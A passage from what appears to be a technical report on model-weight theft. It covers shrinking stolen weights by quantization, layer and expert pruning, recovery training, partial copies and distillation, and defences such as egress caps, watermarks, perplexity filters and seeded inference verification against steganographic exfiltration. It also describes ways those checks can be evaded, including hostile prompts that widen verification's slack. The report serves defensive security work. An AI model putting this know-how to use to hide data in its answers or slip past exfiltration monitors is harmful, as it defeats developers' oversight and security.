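Other researchers have also gone below 1 bit per weight. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that copies at 0.8 to 0.9 bits did about as well as one at 1.11 bits. In *ShamAN-Q*, Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) compressed a 0.6-billion-parameter model to about 0.8 bits and matched an earlier method's result at 1 bit. But both comparisons rely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, so they are weak evidence about performance on harder tasks. *ParetoQ* (2025), which compares retrained models at several bit widths, reports that accuracy is about equal from 1.58 to 3 bits and clearly worse at 1 bit. The weights of those models had to stay rounded after training, so a thief who lets the weights change freely might do somewhat better.

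The payload for a model with one trillion parameters would be 144 GB at 1.15 bits per parameter and 12.5 GB at 0.1 bits. A developer has good reason to plan for a payload near the larger figure, even though the supporting test used a very small model. Nobody has shown that a 12.5 GB copy could do anything useful.

### Multiple-choice scores can hide the damage

The MMLU scores of the repaired copies may understate the damage, since ordinary quantization harms long reasoning more than it lowers scores on general tests. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, found the same pattern when they compressed the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to about 2 bits. When they left out various steps of their method, the average on seven standard tests stayed between 53.7% and 54.8%, but the share of mathematics problems the model solved fell from 43% to between 28% and 37%.

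Pruning, which deletes parts of a model instead of rounding its weights, can do even more hidden damage. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed four of the 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its score fell from 88% to 49% on school mathematics and from 75% to under 3% on short programs. With 64 attempts at each task, however, the pruned model solved 91% of the mathematics problems and 20% of the programming tasks at least once. It could still produce many correct answers, but they had become unlikely, which may explain why fairly short training can restore a lot of ability.

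### Retraining with the original as a teacher

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach models reasoning and agent skills. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The best evidence that a severely compressed model can recover these skills comes from experiments that used the original model as a teacher.

In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of three Qwen3 reasoning models to 2 bits, then adjusted the rounded weights, one part of the model at a time, to restore basic function. Each copy then generated its own answers. For every token in these answers, the original model calculated the probabilities it would have assigned at that point, and training moved the copy's probabilities towards them. The table gives the average score on nine tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and following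 instructions.

| Qwen3 model | Original | 2 bits, ordinary rounding (GPTQ) | After adjustment | After training with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.6% | 2.5% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| 4 billion | 79.9% | 2.7% | 43.0% | 65.0% |
| 8 billion | 81.8% | 2.9% | 50.1% | 70.7% |

The compressed copies were almost useless before further training. After it, the 8B model recovered 86% of its original average, while the smallest model recovered only 67%. If recovery keeps improving with model size, a leading model with hundreds of billions of parameters might recover very well, but the three models tested were far smaller.

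Further training restored less of the model's hard reasoning than its knowledge. The 8B copy kept 90% of the original's score on a version of MMLU but only 61% on competition mathematics, where it solved 44% of the problems and the original solved 72%. At 3 bits it solved 67%. Sukthanker and Cameron reported a smaller loss on a larger model. They shrank a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, about 2 bits per parameter, and it solved 94.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 97.5% for the original. But that test is easier, since the 8B copy made by Zheng and colleagues solved 90.6% of the same set and still did badly on competition problems.

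Retraining pruned models was less successful. When Zhang and colleagues removed about a quarter of their 4B model's parameters and retrained it with the original as a teacher, it recovered about two thirds of its original score. Rounding to 2 bits saves much more space and, in the Qwen3 experiments, did less lasting harm to models of similar size. A thief would therefore gain little from deleting whole layers. Pruning individual weights may work better. *Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a pruned model learns more from the same amount of training than a new one, but that this advantage shrinks as more of the model is removed.

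There is less evidence on agents. *SKIM* (2026) covers pruned and retrained agents with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters that call software tools in a fixed format. The retrained agents recovered most of their original accuracy, even after pruning heavy enough that other methods failed. But the software around these agents blocks any output that breaks the format, which automatically prevents formatting errors. Accuracy on individual tool calls also doesn't show whether an agent could complete a job lasting many hours.

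### Repair without the original

A thief who stole only a compressed copy can't use the original model as a teacher. Training the copy on ordinary text or other models' answers can still help, but it restores much less than training with the original would, and it sometimes makes the copy worse.

In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The original averaged 82.9% on three mathematics tests, and a copy crudely rounded to 3 bits scored under 1%. Training the copy on solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1, raised its score to 61.5%, while using the original as a teacher raised it to 73.6%. The difference was much larger on competition problems, where the copy trained on another model's solutions scored 14%, the copy trained with the original scored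 38%, and the original scored 59%. A copy rounded with GPTQ averaged 72% on the three mathematics tests without any retraining.

*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) found that the effect of further training depended on how a model had learned its skills. The 4-bit copies in the study still performed well before any repair. The table shows scores on a 2025 mathematics competition.

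| | 49B model, trained mainly on examples | 7B model, trained heavily by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 63.5% |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 32.3% | 58.7% |
| Retrained on example answers | 41.5% | 46.1% |
| Retrained with the original as teacher | 45.6% | 62.0% |

Training on example answers repaired most of the damage in the first model but made the second one worse. The second model's examples came from an earlier stage of its training, before reinforcement learning had improved on them, so the model probably unlearned some of that improvement. The public data used by Brown and colleagues might have a similar effect on a modern reasoning model. Their Qwen2 experiments can't show whether it would, because they measured only multiple-choice answers and text prediction.

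A thief can't restore a badly damaged copy's skills by repeating the reinforcement learning, because the copy almost never gets a problem right and so there is little to reward. In one test by Lv and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only from 10.4% to 10.8%. It brought a small further gain after the model had trained with the original as a teacher. In a similar test by Zheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone lowered the score of a 2-bit copy from 41% to 31%.

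The choice of training problems also affects which skills return. Lv and colleagues trained their 2-bit copies mostly on mathematics, and none of the three models could solve any of the programming problems afterwards. Zheng and colleagues included programming in the training, and their 2-bit copy of the 4B model solved 47% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 72% for the original. Training NVIDIA's 4-bit copies on programming alone also restored their mathematical ability, perhaps because those copies had lost much less. A thief who wants to restore a particular dangerous skill may therefore need training problems from that field, which are hard to find for some fields.

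A developer shouldn't rely too heavily on the thief's lack of a teacher, because the original may still be available as a paid service. A billion tokens of its answers would be only about 2 GB. But training on saved answers is less effective than having the original assess the copy's own answers. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a 2-bit copy solved 61% of mathematics problems after the first kind of training and 69% after the second. Customers also usually receive only the text of an answer, without the probabilities used in these experiments, and often without the full reasoning.

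### What the repair would cost

Brown and colleagues calculated that their 1 billion recovery tokens were about 0.01% of the 7 trillion that Qwen2 was trained on. This small percentage is hard to apply to a leading model because Qwen2-1.5B was trained for unusually long for its size, on over 4,600 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the rule of thumb behind Greenblatt's estimate of customer traffic.

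It's also unclear how the amount of recovery data needed grows with model size. The NVIDIA experiments show no simple pattern, since Xin and colleagues needed about 0.3 billion tokens for the 49B model but about 6 billion for a 9B model. The table therefore applies several assumptions to a one-trillion-parameter model that cost $200 million to train on 20 trillion tokens.

| Assumption | Recovery tokens | Share of original training | Cost |
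|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion | 0.005% | $10,000 |
| Upper limit for an earlier 1-bit method | 20 billion | 0.1% | $200,000 |
| Same number of tokens per parameter as Qwen2-1.5B | 670 billion | 3.3% | $6.7 million |
| Best division of training for a very small low-bit model | 2.2 trillion | 11% | $22 million |

The second row uses a figure from *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) for OneBit, a method that turns a trained model into a 1-bit one. The last row comes from *ParetoQ*, where a model with 125 million parameters did best when about 10% of its total training was at low precision. That model had to remain at low precision, so this row probably overstates how much training a thief would need.

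The costs are based on the thief paying about as much per token as the developer did. They cover the training run but not failed attempts, staff or restoring skills the model learned through reinforcement learning. Even so, a well-funded criminal group could afford most of the range, and a state could afford all of it.

The hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores several numbers for each weight while adjusting it. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 TB, or the memory of 200 AI chips with 80 GB each, even if the training is short. The thief also needs people who can run training on that scale. General text is easier to get, since the RedPajama and Magpie datasets are public.

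### Training weights to resist compression

Brown and colleagues also tested defences that a developer could build into the weights, including making them harder to compress. The weights of each layer form a table, and if its rows tend to rise and fall together, a codebook can reuse the same patterns. To discourage this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with an added penalty equal to the sum of the squared covariances between different rows. Covariance measures how strongly two rows vary together.

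The penalty made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress, with the clearest gains at the lowest bit widths. If the payload grew by the same percentage, a 20-day theft would take 20.6 to 22 days. The results were noisy, and the researchers again measured only the error in the weights. They didn't compress the resistant model, retrain it and test its abilities, so the real benefit to a developer could be smaller or larger.

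Making the rows less alike may not help much more, because most of the reduction in size comes from discarding precision the model doesn't need, and changing the rows doesn't affect how much it needs. A developer could get a larger benefit by lowering the bandwidth cap by 10%, which delays every kind of copy by 11%.

### Watermarks that identify a stolen copy

A forensic watermark can help the developer prove after a theft that a model is stolen and find out where it came from, though it doesn't slow the theft itself. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit watermark that records when and where a particular copy was in use. If each data centre has its own mark, the developer can tell from a stolen copy which site leaked it.

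To add the mark, a program makes small changes to many randomly chosen weights in a layer, following a pattern that the developer keeps. It chooses the changes to interfere as little as possible with the model's normal work. The program spreads each bit of the message across all the chosen weights. The developer reads the message by adding up the contributions of those weights, so random changes to individual weights mostly cancel out. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip.

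The researchers then trained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens of instructions and answers. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message. The code has 64 check bits in a block of 511, which is normally enough to correct about seven wrong bits, or 1.4%. The error rate must therefore have been well below 3% when recovery succeeded, and there is little room for more damage.

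This test was mild compared with what a stolen copy might go through. The recovery training of Qwen2-1.5B used over 800 times as many tokens, and the researchers did not read the mark from a compressed copy. The mark might survive compression, because rounding errors are spread across many weights and should partly cancel out, but this needs testing. The researchers marked only one layer and assumed that others would behave the same way. They also didn't test any attempt to remove the mark, which a thief who knows about watermarks would probably make.

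The developer also needs the suspected copy's weights to read this kind of mark, because it can't be read from the model's answers. The developer could get the weights if the thief publishes the model or investigators seize a server, but a thief who keeps the weights private can use the model without exposing the mark.

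## Stealing part of a model, or something smaller than the model

Compression keeps every part of the model but makes it less precise. A thief may instead get exact weights for only part of the model, either because someone cut the connection during the transfer or because the thief chose to take less. Brown and colleagues assumed that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. That seems right when chance determines which part the thief gets, but a carefully chosen half of some large models can keep nearly all of their programming ability.

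### Removing layers

A language model sends each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the previous layer's output. Every layer's output has the same format as its input, so a researcher can delete a layer, connect its neighbours and still have a model that runs.

Deleting some layers of a model lowers its accuracy far more than deleting others. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers of OLMo, a 32-layer model, and measured its accuracy on ten datasets. Without layer 16, accuracy fell by 66% on average. Without layer 14, it fell by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by about 1% on a set of programming tasks.

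The researchers then removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B without retraining it. They deleted one layer at a time, testing the removal of each remaining layer and choosing the one that reduced accuracy least. Average accuracy on eight tests fell from 70.0% to 65.0%. With a much quicker method, which deletes the layers that change their input least, it fell to 60.1%. But the slower method reduced it to 50.2% when the researchers chose the layers using ordinary web text instead of questions like those in the tests.

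They also retrained the reduced models. The table gives the results on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

| Share of layers removed | Chosen by effect on accuracy | Chosen by how little they change the input | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | Close to the other two |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

On the eight tests above, the intact model would score about 55 on this scale. The models that lost a quarter of their layers did better than that, probably because the retraining gave them practice at the tests. The researchers also reported the best result from up to ten rounds of training, which slightly inflates the scores. When 50% or 75% of the layers were removed, the losses were too large for either effect to hide.

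Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so they may understate the damage, as they did for heavily compressed copies. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that after losing many layers, models still answered questions well, but their prediction of ordinary text worsened in proportion to the share of layers removed.

### Removing experts

Mixture-of-experts models are easier to cut down. Their experts hold most of the parameters, so removing a quarter of the experts makes the model about a quarter smaller, according to *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026). Each token still goes through the same number of experts, so the smaller model runs no faster, but speed matters little to a thief.

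Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed up to half the experts from models with as many as one trillion parameters. They ran sample texts through each model. Each time the router, the small network that chooses the experts, picked an expert, they multiplied the weight the router gave it by the size of its output. They averaged these products for each expert and deleted the experts with the lowest averages. They did not retrain the models. The table shows the results for their two largest models, with a simpler rule that deletes the least-used experts for comparison.

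| Model and experts removed | Programming | Fixing real software bugs | Using tools | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, none | 63.6% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 62.4% | 54.0% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 61.9% | 52.2% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| 50%, least used | 1.0% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 50.6% |
| Kimi-K2, none | 63.1% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 78.0% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 77.3% |
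| 50% | 62.4% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 64.3% |
| 50%, least used | 5.6% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |

A copy of Kimi-K2 with only half its experts fixed real software bugs as well as the full model did. It lost more on other tasks, and its score on tool tasks with several rounds of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. The simpler rule of keeping the experts that the router picks most often failed, because a rarely picked expert can still matter a great deal when it is used.

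The sample texts largely determine which abilities survive. When Lasby and colleagues chose experts using general web text instead of programming examples, programming ability collapsed, and some reduced models scored zero. A thief therefore needs examples of the desired skill both for this step and for any retraining.

The version of Kimi-K2 that the researchers pruned already had 4-bit weights, so removing half its experts brings it to a little over 2 bits per original parameter, or roughly 260 to 300 GB. Rounding a whole trillion-parameter model to 2.5 bits per weight gives a similar size, 313 GB, but keeps a broader range of abilities.

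*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) compared removing experts with rounding weights on Qwen3.6-35B, which has 36 billion parameters. With half its experts removed, the model's score rose from 89.0% to 89.6% on one set of programming problems but fell from 77.2% to 72.8% on another. The model also became much worse at predicting general conversation. Rounding all the weights worked better down to 3 bits. Below that, it was better to remove half the experts and round the rest less severely. A 13.3 GB copy made this way solved 91.5% of the first set, while a 13.5 GB copy of the full model at 2 bits solved 84.8%.

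A lower-precision version of the half-sized copy was 11.4 GB, about 2.5 bits per original parameter, and solved 90.2%. Jha also made a copy with only a quarter of the experts. At the same precision, it would be about 6.5 GB, or 1.5 bits per original parameter, but Jha tested it only at 8 bits. The table shows how much of its ability this copy regained after retraining on the original model's answers. The retraining took less than three hours on one small machine.

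| Test | Original | A quarter of the experts | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164 problems) | 89.0% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| MBPP+ (378 problems) | 77.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% |

Jha is an independent researcher, and the work is a preprint on two fairly small models. The best way of choosing experts differed between the two models, which is a reason to be careful with all results of this kind. The method of Lasby and colleagues worked best on the Qwen model. On Google's Gemma-4-26B it did clearly worse than choosing experts by how much weight the router gave them, and with only a quarter of the experts left, the model solved no problems in the first set.

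Methods for choosing experts are still improving. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues searched for the group of experts that best reproduces each layer's original output, then slightly adjusted their weights. On the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this scored up to 14.6 points higher than the best earlier method, with especially large gains when few experts remained. *GEAR²* (2026) recovers part of the loss from removing experts by reusing the outputs of those that remain and adding a small correction trained in only 64 steps, but the researchers didn't test it on writing or long texts.

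An attacker could also shrink a mixture-of-experts model by removing individual units within its experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of these units from six models, which kept 91% to 98% of their performance on average. A developer that estimates the payload size from today's methods should leave some margin for better ones.

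### A chosen half and an accidental half

If a theft is interrupted, the thief has only the part of the model that went out first. Experiments that delete experts at random give some idea of how well such a copy might work. When Jha kept a random half of the Qwen model's experts, the model solved an average of 27% of the HumanEval+ problems over three draws. The Gemma model solved 14%. One random half of the Qwen model predicted code slightly better than the intact model did but solved only 31% of the problems, so a developer has to test a partial copy on real tasks to learn what it can do.

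Retraining narrows the difference. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports results for two models after brief retraining on 2,000 conversations. The table shows the share of the original performance that remained.

| Experts removed | GPT-OSS-20B, chosen | GPT-OSS-20B, random | Qwen3-30B, chosen | Qwen3-30B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 99.4% | 91.8% |
| 50% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 93.4% | 78.8% |

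Retraining restored much of the lost performance. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B kept only 78.5% of its performance after losing a chosen quarter of its experts. But these percentages overstate how well the random copies perform, because many of the tests offer two to four possible answers and a model gets some of them right by guessing. Guessing doesn't produce a working program, which may be why Jha found much larger losses.

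Losing a small part of a model can also do far more damage than its size suggests. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing a few particular experts from DeepSeek-R1 lowered its average on five difficult tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Removing the same number at random left it at 75.5%. If a model depended on five experts like these, a thief who took a random half of its experts would get all five only about 3% of the time. Retraining might repair such a copy, but these experiments didn't include retraining.

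In practice, an interrupted theft may leave a copy that is less useful to the thief than a random half of the weights. If the files list the weights layer by layer and the thief copies them in order, the first half contains nothing from the later layers. The copy would lack the part that turns the model's calculations into words, so it couldn't produce text without major repairs.

A thief who plans to take only part of the model is in a better position. In the *MAESTRO* experiments, choosing and removing a quarter of GPT-OSS-20B's experts took about 24 minutes on a server with eight AI chips. A much larger model would take longer, but the work is mostly running the model on sample texts, and the developer's servers already run the model all day. The developer therefore can't assume that stopping a theft halfway has prevented it, because a thief who chose that half in advance may already have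 everything they wanted.

### Changing the weights during the theft

A slow theft gives the developer time to change the weights while the thief is still copying them. Buck Shlegeris proposed this in 2023 as a moving-target defence. The server regularly alters the weights without changing the model's answers, so pieces copied at different times no longer fit together.

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4. The server can change these weights to 6 and 2, and the result is still 12 times the input. A thief who copied the first weight before the change and the second one after it would have 3 and 2, which give only 6 times the input. The same applies to the large tables of weights in a real model. A tighter bandwidth cap slows the copying, so the weights change more times before the thief finishes.

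Brown and colleagues tested this defence and found that a thief can undo it, although they fully demonstrated this for only one layer of a small model.

### Adapters, code and training methods

An adapter is a much smaller payload than even half a model. A company may take a public model, train a private adapter on its own data, and run the two together. Anyone can download the public model, so a thief needs only the adapter. An adapter for a secret model is worth little by itself, because it can't be used without the weights it modifies.

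Adapters are small because they store the change to each table of weights in a compact form. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. Instead of a full table of changes, a typical adapter stores two smaller ones, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers. An adapter that changes 128 such tables has 16.8 million numbers and takes up 34 MB at 16 bits per number. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg wrote that adapters are usually 10 to 200 MB.

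He considered a team that runs such a model on its own premises and receives about 1 GB of output a day, roughly what he had estimated for his 20 colleagues. If the cap equals that traffic and the thief can use all of it, a 100 MB adapter takes a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. Compressing the answers lets the team lower the cap:

- At a compression ratio of 0.18, the cap falls to 180 MB a day and the theft takes 13 hours.
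- At 0.09, the cap falls to 90 MB a day and the theft takes 27 hours.
- If the model also rewrites its answers briefly, Rinberg estimated about two days.
- If the ten-bit method worked for every answer, which it doesn't, he estimated 25 days.

The thief can compress the adapter too. If it tolerates rounding to 4 bits as well as a large model does, stealing it takes about seven hours instead of 27. To delay the theft of the uncompressed adapter by 30 days, the team would need a cap of 3.3 MB a day. That allows about 550 uncompressed answers of a thousand words each, or 28 for each of 20 people. This might be enough for a team that only asks questions, but not for one that runs AI agents all day.

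A cap does just as little to protect training code and descriptions of training methods. At 100 GB a day, an attacker can send out 1 GB of code in 14 minutes.

### Training a smaller model before leaving

A thief who controls the developer's computers could also use them for distillation, training a small model to imitate the large one and then stealing only the small one. In his 2024 proposal, Greenblatt thought this would be hard to do undetected, since it would occupy many AI chips for a long time. Only some of the developer's chips may be connected suitably for training, and the thief would have to set up the whole training run. He noted that a thief could instead steal the training code and use it elsewhere. Compared with that, distillation inside the cluster would save only the cost of the chips and some training time, so he didn't think it was clearly easier than training a new model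 from scratch, unless chips were extremely scarce.

How conspicuous the work would be depends on the size of the small model. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) used about 4 billion tokens of training to turn a mixture-of-experts model into a small dense one. The small model averaged 58.1% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for a version that started with many random weights.

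The first row of the table uses that amount of training and the size of a comparison model in the same study. The other two rows assume 20 tokens per parameter. For each token, the estimates count about six calculations per parameter of the model being trained, which is a common rule, plus two for each of the 50 billion parameters that the large model is assumed to use. They also assume that a chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second and costs $2 an hour.

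| Small model | Training tokens | Computing needed | Cost | Payload at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 chip-days | $700 | 1.7 GB |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 930 chip-days | $44,000 | 5 GB |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 41,000 chip-days | $1.9 million | 50 GB |

The first run would use an eight-chip server for less than two days, which a company with tens of thousands of chips could easily overlook. But it would produce a weak model, and the thief could probably download a better one for free. The last run would use 1,000 chips for 41 days. Greenblatt's argument therefore holds best for the small models that would be most worth stealing. It is weaker for a narrow skill, which a small model might learn from far less training.

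A thief who distills the model inside the cluster can have the large model score every token the small one generates, which isn't possible elsewhere. In the recovery experiments, this kind of training worked much better than training on saved answers. But a thief who can run programs on the servers can also shrink the payload by removing experts, which takes far less computing and keeps more of the original model.

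The developer may also have already distilled the model. Many companies offer smaller, cheaper versions of their best models, and a thief can steal one of those instead of training their own. A bandwidth cap sized for the largest model gives defenders much less time to stop the theft of a smaller one.

### Copying through the public interface

People can also imitate a model without breaking into anything, by paying for its answers and training their own model on them. An egress cap can't prevent this, because it has to let customers' answers through. According to Brown and colleagues, models made this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. The developer can limit this by checking who its customers are and watching for accounts that collect answers on a large scale.

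The interface can also reveal actual weights, though so far only a small part of them. Brown and colleagues recount that in 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a language model using only its public interface. The final layer turns the model's internal result into a score for every possible next token. If the internal result has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the layer has 800 million weights. That is 0.08% of a model with one trillion parameters, and it includes none of the layers that do most of the computation.

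## Checking that ordinary answers carry no hidden data

An intruder who controls the servers that generate a model's answers could steal the weights by hiding them in answers that look ordinary, a technique called steganography. A developer can close or tightly limit most other routes out of the weight store, such as staff logins, logs and backups, because little data needs to pass through them. But it can't block the answers without ending the service, and at a large company they may come to terabytes a day.

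The thief's speed depends on the cap and on how much of the traffic they can use unnoticed. Cutting the usable share from half to 0.5% slows the thief as much as lowering the cap a hundredfold, but customers notice no difference. A developer that can't lower its cap any further can still slow a theft by checking that the answers are what the model would have written.

### Filters for unlikely text

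The simplest check is whether the outgoing data looks like language. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes running a small language model over everything the servers send and flagging text that the small model finds surprising. Perplexity is the standard measure of surprise. If the small model gave the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

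The four tokens in the earlier compression example had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. On average, the small model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between three equally likely tokens. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would typically have a perplexity of 100,000 or more, so a filter would easily detect them.

A filter like this costs little to run, and it can check saved copies of answers so that customers don't have to wait. It can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. If the developer let through 100 MB of flagged text a day to avoid annoying customers, a thief could get at most 100 MB a day that way, which is very little compared with a 2 TB model. Pictures and sound are harder to check because a text model can't judge them.

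The filter leaves a gap because a question usually has a huge number of plausible answers. In the compression experiments with Mistral-7B, chatbot text compressed to about 1.4 bits per token, so a 500-token answer contains about 700 bits that even a good model can't predict. An intruder who chooses the words could in principle use many of those bits to carry stolen data, and the text would still look normal.

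One reader of the proposal argued that compression was strictly better than a filter. If the text is predictable enough to pass the filter, the developer can compress it and set a lower cap, which is a hard limit on the number of bits. Compression could go further if the machines on both sides of the cap shared the same random numbers, because the link would then only have to carry the difference between the large model's predictions and the small model's. The proposal's author replied that a filter still helps when the intruder controls only some of the machines, and that a developer can apply it before compressing the text. That is true, but a filter does much less against an intruder who controls all the servers.

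### Re-running an answer with the same random numbers

Inference verification addresses the gap more directly: the developer checks whether an answer is the one the model should have given, rather than just a plausible one. Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, including Keri Warr of Anthropic, published a detailed scheme in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

The scheme relies on how a model chooses its words. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and a program then picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same random numbers. In one common method, the program adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

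| Possible next token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| lake | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| road | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Suppose the model writes "lake", but with another seed it might have written "river". A filter would accept either word, but anyone who has the model, the text so far and the seed used can work out that the next word should be "lake". According to *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper on the same technique, a shared seed leaves the server almost no freedom in choosing tokens.

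The check works as follows:

1. A trusted system supplies the seed for each request.
2. A gateway between the servers and the internet records the question, the answer, the seed and the exact version of the model. It doesn't let out any answer that has no matching question.
3. A separate group of trusted machines picks some of the recorded answers at random.
4. These machines run the same model over the question and the answer, and calculate which token the seed should have produced at each position.
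5. They compare the results with the tokens the customer received, and score each difference by how well ordinary numerical error could explain it.
6. If there are too many differences that are hard to explain, the security staff investigate. They can also slow down the customer's account or isolate the server.

In the fourth step, the machines take the customer's text as it stands and calculate the next token at every position. If they wrote a new answer instead, a single different token would change everything after it and make the rest of the comparison useless. Using the existing text also uses the chips more efficiently, because a model can process all its positions at once. Rinberg's team estimated that writing an answer is typically three to five times less efficient.

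### Why honest machines sometimes disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and the load. This causes the same small differences that complicate text compression.

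These errors are tiny and usually change nothing. In the example above, "lake" beats "river" by 0.3, far more than a typical rounding error. But if the totals were 2.4000 and 2.3999, the trusted machine might choose "river" even though nobody had done anything wrong.

Rinberg's team found that more than 98% of tokens matched when they re-ran an answer with its seed. They also sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that about 5% of the points in the text had more than one continuation. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 0.2%. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated runs on the same input differed somewhere from the first run. A developer that treated every mismatch as an attack would therefore have constant false alarms.

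The developer can try to remove the differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) recommends this, and cites work showing that results are identical if the hardware, the software and the number of simultaneous requests stay the same. That number changes constantly on a busy service, and one method that allows for this added about 60% to the cost of running the model. The developer would also need to use the same type of chip to produce the answers and to check them. It would still have to compare the answers, but it would no longer have to tolerate any mismatches.

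### How much room the check leaves

Rinberg's team sorted tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding error could reasonably explain it. Otherwise, it is suspicious if the model ranked it near the top and dangerous if the model did not.

The researchers calculated the most information anyone could convey using only tokens the check accepts, rather than trying to predict what a clever thief would do. A position where the check accepts only one token can't convey anything, and a position where it accepts two can convey at most one bit. If a 500-token answer has 490 positions with one acceptable token and ten with two, it can convey at most 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. Without the check, each token could be any of more than 100,000, so the answer could convey about 17 bits per token, or about 8,500 bits in total.

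The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the usable information to less than 0.5% of the maximum, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, but this figure is best treated as approximate because the results section shows the trade-off between false alarms and usable information only in graphs. The chosen settings allowed up to 0.5% of tokens to count as suspicious. The check worked slightly less well with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

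The figure of 200 assumes that, without verification, a thief could use all 17 bits of every token. Customers would then receive nonsense and complain. The compression experiments suggest that a thief who has to keep the text plausible can use at most about 1.4 bits per token. Verification reduces this to a little under 0.09 bits, which is half a percent of 17, and so slows the theft about 16 times. This is also the fairer figure for a developer that already compresses its answers and has lowered its cap to match.

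In other ways the estimate is cautious, because it assumes that the thief knows the seed and has an exact copy of the model's probabilities outside the data centre, which is hard to arrange before stealing the model. But the team calibrated the check on ordinary prompts, and an accomplice can send unusual ones. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that hostile prompts reduced the slowdown from 200-fold to between 60-fold and 118-fold, depending on the model. The paper recommends adjusting the allowance for rounding error to how predictable the text is at each point.

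Even a small amount of hidden data per token can add up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a figure of about 0.1 bits per token for a cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second. If an intruder controlled every answer, the hidden traffic could reach 40 megabits per second, enough to send 1 TB in under three days. This is a deliberate worst case. Such a cluster would write 35 trillion tokens a day, about three times the earlier estimate for all of Google's products.

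Nobody has published results for a leading commercial model. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one generate candidates for the next few tokens. Some versions accept any candidate that is likely enough, which would leave more room for hidden data.

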